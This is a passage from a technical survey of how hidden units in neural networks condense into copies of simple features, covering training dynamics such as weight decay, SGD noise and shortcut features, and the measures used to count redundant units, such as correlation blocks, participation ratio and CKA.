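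The size of the starting weights determines whether units condense into copies. If both layers start with a standard deviation of $m^{-\gamma}$, the theory puts the boundary at $\gamma = 1/2$ in the limit of infinite width $m$. Input weights barely move relative to their starting size when the starting weights are larger than this, and move arbitrarily far when they are smaller. Theorems establish the amount of movement, but the evidence that units condense whenever they move far is mostly experimental. According to Xu, Zhang and Zhou, the Kaiming and Xavier schemes, which are the defaults in common software, correspond to $\gamma = 1/2$. Because this is exactly on the boundary, the theory makes no clear prediction for a network with default settings.

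### Weight decay from large weights

Weight decay can cause condensation even when the starting weights are large. It adds $-\lambda a_k$ and $-\lambda r_k$ to the first two equations and leaves the equation for $\theta_k$ unchanged, so any effect on direction must be indirect. Xu, Lin and colleagues traced this effect in a network of 200 units trained on four points. Two ReLU units can reproduce the target curve, which is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. Training went through three stages.

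1. *Fitting.* The network fits the four points quickly, and the loss reaches its minimum at epoch 447. The directions of the units are still widely scattered. Because of the weight decay, a small error remains, close to $\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. Here $K$ is the tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training points.
2. *Compression.* Weight decay shrinks the units until about epoch 16,000. As they shrink, $K$ shrinks too, so the remaining error grows and the peaks of $g$ become higher. The units begin to turn towards them.
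3. *Condensation.* The sizes are now nearly constant, and the directions within each group converge. By epoch 80,000 the active units form two tight groups, and the network's curve is close to the target. The error on new points falls late, long after the network has fitted the training points.

The equations also give the speed of the last stage. A surviving unit with $a_k = r_k$ keeps a constant size only if growth cancels decay, which requires $g = \lambda/2$. Near a peak of this height, a unit at a small angle $\delta$ from the peak obeys

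$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -2\cdot\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sin\delta \approx -\lambda\,\delta,$$

as long as the peak itself stays still. The angle therefore shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, and halving the weight decay doubles the time that condensation takes. In a small Transformer, Xu, Lin and colleagues also saw rows of the attention weights align under strong weight decay.

For a given error, $g$ can have at most $4n$ peaks and troughs with $n$ training examples, whatever the width. Four training points allow no more than 16 directions, so 200 units that all settle on them must include many copies. This is about as close as theory comes to making copies inevitable. It does not determine how many units go to each direction, and neither does the penalty. For a group of units that share a direction,

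$$\tfrac12\sum_k \left(a_k^2 + r_k^2\right) \;\ge\; \sum_k |a_k|\,r_k ,$$

with equality when $|a_k| = r_k$. If all the head weights in the group have the same sign, the right side is the size of the group's effective weight. One large unit and fifty small ones thus have the same penalty and compute the same function.

On a fixed layer, copies lowered the penalty for a given effective weight, but here the input weights that produce each copy also add to the penalty. On the toy distribution, if colour and shape are the inputs and the units have no biases, the smallest penalty for the required margin is about 2.83, compared with 4 for units that use only colour. Units reach this joint optimum by weighting the two features equally, so the network has no tilt towards colour. Unequal copies can tilt a classifier only if the network is away from the joint optimum, or if one feature is harder for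 a hidden unit to compute than the other.

### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise can also make units coincide. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from the fact that if two units in a layer have the same input weights, bias and outgoing weights, every example gives them the same gradient. They therefore remain identical for the rest of training, for any batch size and learning rate. It is harder to establish whether noise makes two different units identical in the first place.

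In one dimension there is an exact condition. Let $\Delta$ be the distance from the state in which the units coincide, $L(\Delta)$ the average loss, and

$$D(\Delta) = \frac{\eta}{2\beta}\cdot\text{variance of the single-example gradients at }\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ the batch size. The coincident state attracts if

$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0$$

and does not attract if this sum is negative. The second term appears because the noise vanishes at $\Delta=0$ and grows in proportion to $\Delta$ nearby. Noise of this kind multiplies the distance by random factors, and such factors shrink it on balance. A 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves $1.1\times0.9 = 0.99$ of the original distance. With enough noise, training can settle at $\Delta = 0$ even where the loss has a local maximum and separate units would fit the data better.

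Chen and colleagues then looked for coinciding units in two image networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between the weights of every pair of units in a layer and found large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. Training for longer at a high learning rate did too, and it also improved final accuracy. Changing the batch size had no consistent effect, although the condition above depends on batch size as directly as on learning rate. The theory for coinciding units is based on a toy network with two units, so the experiments show that clusters form but not that noise causes them.

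Noise alone may not turn units into copies in a deep network, where the input weights of two units can differ in hundreds of directions. In *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) point out that noise of equal strength in all directions can trap a pair by itself only if the units differ in a single direction. When they differ in more, most random steps are sideways and increase the distance between them. Weight decay or the slope of the loss then has to bring the units together, unless the noise is concentrated in few directions, as real gradient noise often is. In Ramachandran and Sra's experiments with AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, the decay helped drive the merging.

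### Units that start out identical

A network that started with copies could never get rid of them if coincident units always stayed together. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, tested this by giving groups of hidden units the same starting weights in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Test accuracy fell as the number of distinct units decreased, and in some cases duplicates seemed to lower it more than having fewer units did. Adding a little independent noise to each duplicate's starting weights restored the accuracy.

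They also built ConstNet, a deep convolutional network in which all the features in a layer start out identical. By symmetry, it should behave like a network with one feature per layer, but it reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks. The graphics processors used for training add numbers in a varying order, and the tiny rounding differences were enough to make the features diverge.

These results fit the condition for attraction. Early in training, a network with many identical units can reduce its loss a lot by making them different, so $L''(0)$ is strongly negative and small differences grow. Later, when distinct units no longer help much, noise or weight decay can bring some of them back together. The signs of the head weights also matter. In the equations for a ReLU unit, two units with the same direction and $|a_k| = r_k$ keep turning together if their head weights have the same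 sign, even when one is much larger than the other. If the signs differ, the units turn in opposite directions and separate.

### Why a simple feature attracts more units

Every mechanism described so far can produce copies of any feature that correlates with the error, regardless of how simple the feature is. Gradient noise selects features by their strength. In a linear network that Chen and colleagues analysed, a component of the data disappears from the weights during training if its correlation with the target is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$, where $\zeta$ is the amplitude of the noise. A complex feature can be above or below this threshold.

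*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) illustrates the advantage of a simple feature with an "exclusive or" task. Each input has $M$ coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, which is +1 exactly when the first two coordinates differ. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples, and the other coordinates are noise.

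At the start of training, when a unit's weights are small and random, its weight on the shortcut gets a push proportional to $p-\tfrac12$ that is about the same for every unit in the layer. The core feature gives almost no push, because the patterns $(+1,-1)$ and $(-1,+1)$ both have label +1 but push the unit's weights in opposite directions. These pushes cancel unless the unit is active for one pattern and inactive for the other. For a random unit, this happens only when the noise coordinates leave it close to its threshold, which occurs in a fraction of order $1/\sqrt M$ of the examples. Units therefore learn the simple feature from almost any starting direction, while the complex feature mainly affects units that already happen to distinguish its patterns.

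LaBonte and Muthukumar followed the training of both layers from this starting point to the end. At first, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its head weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, and the network soon relies on the shortcut alone. Weights in the direction of the core feature can grow at a similar exponential rate, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt M$. In the last and longest part of training, the network classifies the ordinary examples by a large margin, so their gradients almost vanish and the weights on the core feature stop growing before the feature becomes important.

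The theorem requires exceptions to be very rare, with $1-p$ much smaller than $1/\log M$. As $M$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training would be enough, at least up to slowly growing factors, to learn the exclusive or. The proof also shows that in every unit, the weight on the shortcut exceeds all the other parts combined. In the terms of the replication hypothesis, the simple feature gets all $m$ units.

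### A limit without complex features

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion about the end of training. In their data, one input coordinate, like colour, separates the classes perfectly with a single threshold. There can be any number of other coordinates, which predict the label only through a nonlinear boundary, and at least one of them is also enough for perfect accuracy. All the coordinates are independent given the label.

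The proof uses the limit of infinite width, in which a layer becomes a distribution of units instead of a list. If training in this limit converges from starting weights that allow the units to move, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier over both layers. Morwani and colleagues proved that this classifier is unique and that its units are of only two kinds, in equal proportion. When the gap between each class and zero is $\gamma$ on the simple coordinate $x_1$, the output is a positive multiple of

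$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\gamma x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-\gamma x_1).$$

The other coordinates could take any value without changing the prediction. One can read this as the most extreme form of replication, with infinitely many copies of one feature. But it goes further than the hypothesis, because no units remain for the complex feature and a new head could not recover it.

The theorem does not isolate the effect of simplicity, because its assumptions also make the simple feature stronger. It requires $\gamma\ge1$, so the two classes are at least 2 apart on the simple coordinate, while examples of different classes can be as close as 1 on each complex coordinate.

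Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with one hidden layer on frozen features from a pretrained ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 numbers per image. They split each input into its part in a small subspace and the remainder, then combined the parts of two different images. On Waterbirds, where the subspace had three dimensions, swapping the remainder changed 6.8% of predictions, and swapping the subspace part changed 36%. On ImageNet, where it had 150 dimensions, swapping the remainder changed 13%, and swapping the subspace part changed 99.8%. The remainder was still predictive, since a second network trained on it alone scored 89.9% on Waterbirds, against 90.3% for the first.

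Networks in the *lazy regime* can rely too heavily on a simple feature without condensation, which contradicts one version of the hypothesis. In this regime, the starting weights are so large that the hidden units hardly change during training. Morwani and colleagues proved, for a more specialized dataset, that the maximum-margin classifier in this regime also ignores every coordinate except the simple one. In the experiments, the input weights of lazy networks kept a high rank throughout training, so the units had not gathered into a few directions, yet the predictions again depended mostly on a small subspace.

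### Late core features and separate groups of units

A network may learn the complex feature if the shortcut sometimes fails. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters* using parities. A parity of degree $k$ is the product of $k$ coordinates, each +1 or −1, and is harder to learn for larger $k$. The core feature is a high-degree parity that always equals the label, and the spurious feature is a lower-degree parity on other coordinates that agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples.

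At the start of training, the gradient for the spurious coordinates stands out far more clearly than the gradient for the core coordinates. For degrees 4 and 10 and $M$ coordinates in all, the ratio between the two is of order $(2p-1)M^3$. This comparison covers only the first gradient. Extending it to a result about learning the spurious feature required a modified procedure that trained one layer at a time.

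The next step concerns what happens once part of the network predicts as well as the spurious feature allows. Its best output, with the logistic loss, is then $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ times the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues showed that the gradient for the core feature in the rest of the network is

$$4p(1-p)$$

times what it would be without the spurious correlation. At $p=0.9$ this factor is 0.36, and at $p=0.99$ it is about 0.04. As $p$ approaches 1, which is the case of the swans and bears, it goes to zero. A simpler spurious feature reaches this state earlier, so the slowdown affects more of the training.

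The experiments used two-layer networks with 100 units and an unlimited supply of new examples. The networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or more reliable, but they still learned it completely even at $p=0.99$. At $p=0.9$ the units split into two groups, one with larger weights on the spurious coordinates and one with larger weights on the core coordinates. The spurious group persisted after the networks had learned the core feature. This is partly because some spurious weight remains after any finite training, as it does in a head trained on fixed features. Qiu and colleagues also derived a condition under which a spurious unit receives no gradient on the core coordinates and so cannot switch groups.

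These results have two limits. First, networks do not always learn simple features first. With staircase functions, which combine parities of increasing degree, the networks learned spurious and core features of degrees 7 and 14 at the same time. Second, the arguments about the later phases start from a network that already consists of separate spurious and core parts. Qiu and colleagues write that proving that the parts remain disjoint seems particularly difficult.

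LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same separation in simulations of the exclusive-or problem when they kept the share of exceptions constant and large enough. Some of the network's ten units switched to the core feature, and the rest stayed with the shortcut. More units switched as exceptions became more common. Of the results on training considered here, this comes closest to the second claim of the replication hypothesis, because the number of units per feature changes in a controlled setting. However, the simulations varied the shortcut's reliability, not its simplicity.

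Their theory for this case covers one idealized unit. In it, the core feature grows exponentially at the rate

$$2p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

while it is still small and the shortcut has reached its equilibrium. The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. It can be used to estimate when the core feature overtakes the shortcut within that unit, but not how many units in a real layer will make the change.

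### From the order of learning to the number of copies

Getting from these results to the replication hypothesis requires predicting how many units the simple and complex features each get when both survive. In the theorems of LaBonte and Muthukumar and of Morwani and colleagues, the simple feature gets all the units. Qiu and colleagues' lemmas compare gradients and do not determine the sizes of the two groups. None of these results predicts a split such as 462 units for colour and 50 for shape.

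The result of Min and colleagues can be used to count the units for each class, but not for each feature. Every unit that starts with a positive head weight and responds to at least one positive example ends in the group for the positive class. If the signs are random, each class gets about half of the units that stay active. Each group is drawn towards the sum of the inputs of its class, and for bears this sum contains both blackness and any part of the shape that has a nonzero average. If two features are equally simple and equally strong, each unit will tend to combine them, so neither gets more copies than the other.

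For features of unequal complexity, a prediction would have to include at least three quantities:

- the share of starting directions from which units turn towards each feature,
- the share of units that shrink to nothing or stop responding,
- the number of units that change direction after the simple feature has removed most of the error.

The exclusive-or calculation is a reason to expect the simple feature to gain a large share of the units early in training, and the factor $4p(1-p)$ is a reason to expect few changes later. Both support the prediction that the simple feature gets more units, but neither establishes how many more, which may also depend on width, learning rate, weight decay and starting scale. Most of the theorems assume plain gradient descent or SGD, and an optimizer such as Muon, which evens out the size of each weight update across directions, could assign units to features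 differently.

Counting copies is also ambiguous in a network with one hidden layer. In the exclusive-or problem, a single ReLU unit can follow the shortcut, but no single unit can compute the core feature. The smallest ideal network uses four units together to compute it, so those four units form one complete representation rather than four copies. Deep networks avoid this problem because their earlier layers can assemble a complex feature, which one unit in the penultimate layer may then represent. The theorems for a single hidden layer don't cover the training of those earlier layers.

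## How the copying of features is measured

Theory does not determine how many units each feature receives, so researchers have to measure it in trained networks. They have no standard method, and every common measure is also affected by something other than the number of copies, such as noise, range or the choice of images. The differences between the measures are easiest to see in a small layer whose contents are known.

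Take a layer of 30 units. Colour $c$ drives 26 of them and shape $s$ drives the other four, the same numbers that Addepalli and colleagues counted in their coloured-digit network. Each unit also has its own independent noise $e_i$:

$$u_i = \sqrt{0.95}\,c + \sqrt{0.05}\,e_i \quad\text{or}\quad u_i = \sqrt{0.95}\,s + \sqrt{0.05}\,e_i .$$

If $c$, $s$ and the noise all have variance 1, any two colour units have a correlation of 0.95, and so do any two shape units. We assume for now that colour and shape are unrelated in the images, so a colour unit and a shape unit have a correlation of 0.

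### Correlations between units

The most direct method is to run $n$ images through the network and compute the Pearson correlation of every pair of units,

$$C_{ij} = \frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}\frac{\big(u_i(x_b)-\bar u_i\big)\big(u_j(x_b)-\bar u_j\big)}{s_i\,s_j},$$

where $\bar u_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $i$. The units of a layer come in an arbitrary order, so copies are scattered across the matrix at first. A clustering algorithm can put similar units next to each other, and copies then appear as square blocks along the diagonal. The example layer has one block of 26 units and one of 4. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* shows blocks of this kind for the coloured digits.

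The sign of a correlation matters little here, because the head can give a unit a negative weight. A unit that correlates at −0.95 with the colour units is as redundant as one that correlates at +0.95, so the clustering should use absolute or squared correlations.

Some units that track the same feature have only a moderate correlation. For example, if colour $c$ varies uniformly from −1 to 1, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c)$ and one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-c)$ have a correlation of −0.6. Both depend only on colour, and the head can recover $c$ exactly by subtracting the second from the first.

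With few images, unrelated units also correlate by chance. Their squared correlation averages about $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ images, or 0.016 for 64 images. But a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, so a couple of them should reach a correlation of 0.5 by chance.

### Correlation with a known feature

Blocks show which units group together but not what each group detects. If the colour and shape of every image are known, each unit can be compared with them directly. Addepalli and colleagues call a unit a colour unit if its correlation with the image's colour is above 0.9, and define shape units the same way. In the example layer, every unit correlates at $\sqrt{0.95}\approx0.97$ with its own feature, so this method gives the right counts.

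Units that mix features are harder to count. When colour and shape are uncorrelated, a unit's squared correlations with the two sum to at most 1. A unit that combines them equally therefore has a correlation of at most 0.71 with each and counts as a copy of neither. Mixed units occur in practice. In one network from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the penultimate units that ended up with the most information about the hard feature were those that had carried the most about the easy feature early on. Most of the 64 units still varied more with the easy feature at the end.

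The cut-off also favours features that units represent cleanly. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c)$ above depends on colour alone, but its correlation with colour is 0.894, just below the cut-off. Similarly, 26 units that each have a correlation of 0.89 with shape would not count as shape units, although their average could be a very accurate measure of shape. If complex features tend to be noisier, a cut-off could make them falsely appear to have fewer copies. Reporting the counts at several cut-offs would reveal this problem.

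Two units can also pass the cut-off without being close copies. If each correlates at 0.9 with colour, they may correlate with each other at only 0.62.

### Similarity of input weights

Copies can also be identified without any images, by comparing the weights that feed into each unit. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, use the cosine similarity

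$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}.$$

Each unit starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, as long as the average similarity between their members exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Because the threshold applies to the average, some pairs within a cluster can be less similar than $\tau$. If $m$ units end up in $m_f$ clusters, the method keeps one unit per cluster and counts the other $m-m_f$ as redundant. This count depends heavily on $\tau$, so Ayinde and colleagues report it for a range of thresholds.

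This is copying in the sense of condensation, which is not always the same as sharing a feature. Before the activation function, the correlation between two units is

$$\frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top\Sigma\, w_i}\,\sqrt{w_j^\top\Sigma\, w_j}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This equals the cosine only if those inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the previous layer already contains two colour copies, one unit can read the first and another the second. Their weights have a cosine of 0 and their values are identical. The opposite error occurs with the weights $(1,\,0.3)$ and $(1,\,-0.3)$, which have a cosine of 0.83. If the second input has ten times the range of the first, the two units correlate at −0.8.

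The cosine also ignores biases, so two ReLU units with the same weights can respond to different images. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the test images.

### Effective dimension

A single number can summarize the redundancy of a whole layer. The *participation ratio* is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance or correlation matrix, the variances along the layer's independent directions. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $D$. Very small eigenvalues hardly affect it, whereas each of them would add a full unit to the matrix rank.

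In the correlation matrix of the example, the colour block contributes one large eigenvalue, $1+25\times0.95=24.75$, and the shape block contributes $1+3\times0.95=3.85$. The other 28 eigenvalues are 0.05 each. The eigenvalues add up to 30, so

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{30^2}{24.75^2+3.85^2+28\times0.05^2}=\frac{900}{627.5}\approx1.43.$$

All 30 units are active, but the layer's effective dimension is about 1.4. It is below 2, despite there being two features, because the units are split so unequally between them. With 15 copies of each feature, it would be 2.2. The effective dimension cannot identify the groups, because a single group of 30 units that all correlate with one another at 0.83 also gives 1.43.

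The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. For a correlation matrix, the participation ratio is therefore another way of writing the *redundancy score*, the average squared correlation between different units:

$$R=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2,\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)R}.$$

The example layer has $R\approx0.69$. *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation* (He, Guo and Jin, 2026) uses this form of the score. It adapts the score from *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which divides the sum by $m-1$ instead of $m(m-1)$. The older version gives 20.6 for the example layer and grows with the number of units, so it cannot be used to compare layers of different widths.

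The eigenvalue ratio measures different things depending on whether the eigenvalues come from the correlation or the covariance matrix. The covariance ratio is the same for $d$ exact copies of a unit as for one unit with $\sqrt d$ times the range. A linear head with a squared penalty also treats these cases alike, so the covariance ratio is informative about how strongly the head favors the feature. Only the correlation matrix can distinguish exact copies from a single unit with a larger range.

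The ratio is also biased when the number of images is small. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with $P$ inputs and $Q$ units sampled from a much larger population, the usual estimate follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

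The formula assumes that all three quantities are large. In an artificial network, every unit of a layer can be observed, so the measurement needs correcting only for the limited number of images. For a layer with a true ratio of 50, the measured ratio would be about 33 with 100 images and 49.8 with 10,000. Using too few images makes a diverse layer look redundant. Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by averaging only over products in which no image or unit appears twice, and they provide a version that corrects only for the number of images.

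Noise has the opposite effect. If every unit of the example layer received extra independent noise with variance 1, the covariance ratio would rise from 1.43 to 5.0. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for Transformers, where the estimates are averages of a token's internal state over several contexts. The noise variance differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in dimension. Splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between the halves corrects for this, because independent noise then cancels on average.

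### Reconstruction from a random subset

If a layer is redundant, a few of its units should be enough to predict the rest. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, test this by choosing $w$ units at random and fitting the best linear map from their values to the whole layer,

$$\hat u(x) = A\,u_{\text{subset}}(x).$$

Doimo and colleagues then compute $R^2$, the share of each unit's variance that the map predicts, and average it over the units, giving more weight to those that vary more. They also average the absolute values of the correlations between different units' prediction errors. They treat a subset as a clone if $R^2$ is close to 1 and the errors are nearly uncorrelated.

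A layer can have clones but no copies, for example when each of its 512 units is a random mixture of 12 independent features. The correlation between two units is then typically only about 0.29, which is far too low to form a block in the matrix, but almost any 12 units can reconstruct the other 500 exactly. This method therefore measures redundancy in the layer as a whole.

It can also overlook a feature with few units. A random subset of five units from the example layer has a 46% chance of containing no shape unit. Such a subset still reaches an $R^2$ of 0.82, because it predicts the colour units well and they make up most of the layer. The average error correlation doesn't reveal the problem, since it is 0.09 for a subset of five colour units, slightly lower than the 0.11 for a subset with four colour units and one shape unit. When the subset contains no shape unit, the errors of the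 four shape units are strongly correlated, but these units form only 6 of the 435 pairs.

Doimo and colleagues also check that the subset classifies the training data without error when used with the head's original weights. If the training data contained only white swans and black bears, a subset that didn't encode shape would also pass this test, because color alone separates the two classes.

### Share of the layer's variance

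Another option is to ask how much of the layer's variation follows from one feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* fits a linear regression that predicts all units from the value of a feature $f$, and defines the share of variance that $f$ explains as

$$R_f^2 = 1-\frac{\text{average of } \|u(x)-W f(x)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|u(x)\|^2}.$$

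Here $u(x)$ is the list of unit values with their means subtracted, and $W$ contains the regression weights. The weights are fitted on one set of examples and the score is computed on another, so the score can be negative if the fit does not generalise. In the example layer, colour explains 82% of the variance, shape 13% and noise the remaining 5%.

A hard feature may get a low share because the units represent the parts it is computed from instead of its final value. The hard feature in these experiments was whether the sum of four binary inputs is odd. A unit that detects one particular pattern of the four inputs helps compute this, but it correlates only weakly with the answer. The researchers therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each possible pattern. The easy feature still dominated when the network learned both at once. The gap disappeared when the network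 had learned the hard feature first.

The share of variance a feature explains also doesn't reliably show whether the network uses it. The same researchers changed the penultimate layer's activations by adding the average difference between examples with and without a feature. This reversed the network's answer for that feature and left its answer for the other one unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, although the network's original answers for both were correct. When they kept only the two largest principal components, the directions with the most variance, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Effective dimension can therefore be low even when the layer contains a complex feature.

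A related measure from the same experiments is closer to a count of copies. It rescales all units to variance 1, fits a logistic regression that predicts the feature, and converts the absolute coefficients into shares $p_i$ with a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1. The *sparsity* is then

$$1+\frac{\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log m},$$

which is 0 when all $m$ units contribute equally and close to 1 when one unit dominates. The softmax depends on the overall size of the coefficients, however, so a stronger penalty in the regression makes any feature look more widely spread.

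### When colour and shape agree

So far colour and shape have varied independently. In the swans and bears data they agree in every training picture ($c=s$). Colour units and shape units then correlate at 0.95, and the two blocks merge into one. The network and its weights are the same in both columns of the table.

| Measure on the 30-unit layer | Colour and shape independent | Colour and shape always agree |
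|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the correlation matrix | 26 and 4 | one block of 30 |
| Units above 0.9 with colour | 26 | 30 |
| Units above 0.9 with shape | 4 | 30 |
| Redundancy score | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Participation ratio | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| Variance explained by colour | 82% | 95% |
| Variance explained by shape | 13% | 95% |

In the last two rows, the shares add up to 190% because the regression counts the same variance toward both features. The experiments with easy and hard features avoid this double counting by using statistically independent features.

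The counts can go wrong even when two features agree only partly. If the features have a correlation of at least 0.62, a single unit can pass a cut-off of 0.9 for both. In the toy distribution, colour and shape correlate at 0.92, so exact copies of colour would also count as shape units. Two balanced yes-or-no features that agree in 95% of images, about the rate for bird and background in Waterbirds, have a correlation of 0.9.

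Copies of different features can therefore be told apart only on images where the features vary independently. A simple way to arrange this is to use equal numbers of black bears, white bears, black swans and white swans. Another is to subtract the average of each class before computing correlations. This works for the toy distribution, where the noise in colour and the noise in shape are independent. It fails if every member of a class has exactly the same colour and shape, because subtracting the average then leaves no variation in either feature.

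### Neural collapse

Training can remove the differences between units. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) tracked the penultimate layer as training continued and found that the variation within each class shrank towards zero and that the class averages became equally large and equally far apart. This pattern is called *neural collapse*. According to *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, the head's weights also line up with the class averages, and the network in effect assigns a new example to the class with the nearest average.

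*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) formally defines neural collapse, and its effect on copy counts follows from that definition. For $K$ equally frequent classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches $-1/(K-1)$ once the overall mean is subtracted. With two classes this is −1, so the averages are exact opposites. After complete collapse, each unit has one value for all bears and one for all swans. Any two units that distinguish the classes then correlate at +1 or −1, whether they detect colour, shape or anything else.

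With more classes, the effect is weaker but still large. The $K$ class averages spread equally over $K-1$ directions, so the participation ratio of the covariance matrix is $K-1$. For ten classes it is 9, no matter how many features the network has learned or how often it has copied them. In a layer of 512 units with equal variance, a participation ratio of 9 gives a redundancy score of 0.11, or a typical correlation of about 0.33.

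Subtracting the class averages is less useful after collapse, when the training examples of each class gather near a single point, because the small residuals left over may be mostly noise. Inputs that combine features in new ways are a better test. A white bear, for example, may land away from both classes' points, and its position can show which units respond to colour and which respond to shape.

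### Shifts that raise correlations

Unusual images bring a problem of their own, because a distribution shift can make units correlate even though the network has not changed. He and colleagues prove this for a simple model. Before the shift, the units are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The shift then adds $\alpha v$ to the layer, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ is a random strength that differs between images, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The new correlation between units $i$ and $j$ is

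$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sigma^2 v_i v_j}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2v_i^2)(1+\sigma^2v_j^2)}}.$$

If the shift affects at least two units, some correlations become nonzero and the redundancy score rises. If $\sigma^2=1$ and the shift affects all 30 units of a layer equally, every pair of units has a correlation of 0.5. The participation ratio then falls from 30 to 3.6, although no unit has become a copy of another. The input weights stay the same, so their cosine similarities do not change.

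He and colleagues use this effect to detect corrupted input in networks that process both sound and video. Their method treats the sound or the video as shifted if its score exceeds the other's by at least 0.05. The score rose with the severity of the corruption. It varied more when they computed it from small batches, but stayed higher for corrupted data than for clean data.

Niu and colleagues found the same relation for a ResNet-50 on images with added noise. They studied *test-time adaptation*, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights on unlabelled test data. Before any adjustment, the score was already higher for more severe noise. It then rose sharply when adaptation failed and the network began assigning every image to the same class. Higher redundancy and lower accuracy on shifted data can therefore both result from the shift, so finding them together is not evidence that copies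 caused the errors.

The theorem assumes that the units are initially uncorrelated. If they are already correlated, a shift can lower the score. For example, if two units correlate at 0.95 and the shift pushes them in opposite directions with $\sigma^2=0.95$, their correlation drops to zero. The example layer's score also falls, from 0.90 to 0.69, when the images change from white swans and black bears to all four combinations of colour and animal. A good test set would break the link between colour and shape but otherwise resemble the training images as closely as possible.

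### Blocks of similar layers

Another kind of block appears in the literature on representations and is easy to confuse with a group of copies. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures the similarity between two layers, so each row and column of its matrix is a layer instead of a unit. For layers $X$ and $Y$, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle p_X^i,p_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}},$$

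where $p_X^i$ lists the scores of the $n$ images on the $i$-th principal component of $X$, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_X^i$ is the variance of that component. If the first component dominates in both layers, CKA is close to $\langle p_X^1,p_Y^1\rangle^2$. A bright block then means that many consecutive layers share one dominant component.

Like the covariance ratio, CKA cannot distinguish many copies from one unit with a larger range.

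*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the dominant component to a small group of images. These images had blue backgrounds for one very deep ResNet and white backgrounds for a second network with the same design but different starting weights. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest scores on this component made the block disappear in all three networks examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

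A few such images can also distort the correlations within a layer. If 1% of the images raise every unit by ten standard deviations, units that are otherwise unrelated correlate at about 0.5. A simple check for this distortion is to recompute the matrix without the most strongly activating images. The colour block in the example layer would still appear, because its units also correlate on ordinary images.

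## Controlled experiments with known features

When researchers build the features into the data, they know which features a network could have learned and can compare these with the ones it uses. Most such experiments measure how much the outputs depend on each feature. The coloured-digit test also includes a count of units and is the main direct evidence for the replication hypothesis.

### Slabs and stacked images

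Shah and colleagues' main artificial dataset has 50 coordinates. A single threshold on one of them separates the two classes. Each of the other 49 is a 5-slab, in which the classes alternate across five bands. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly on its own.

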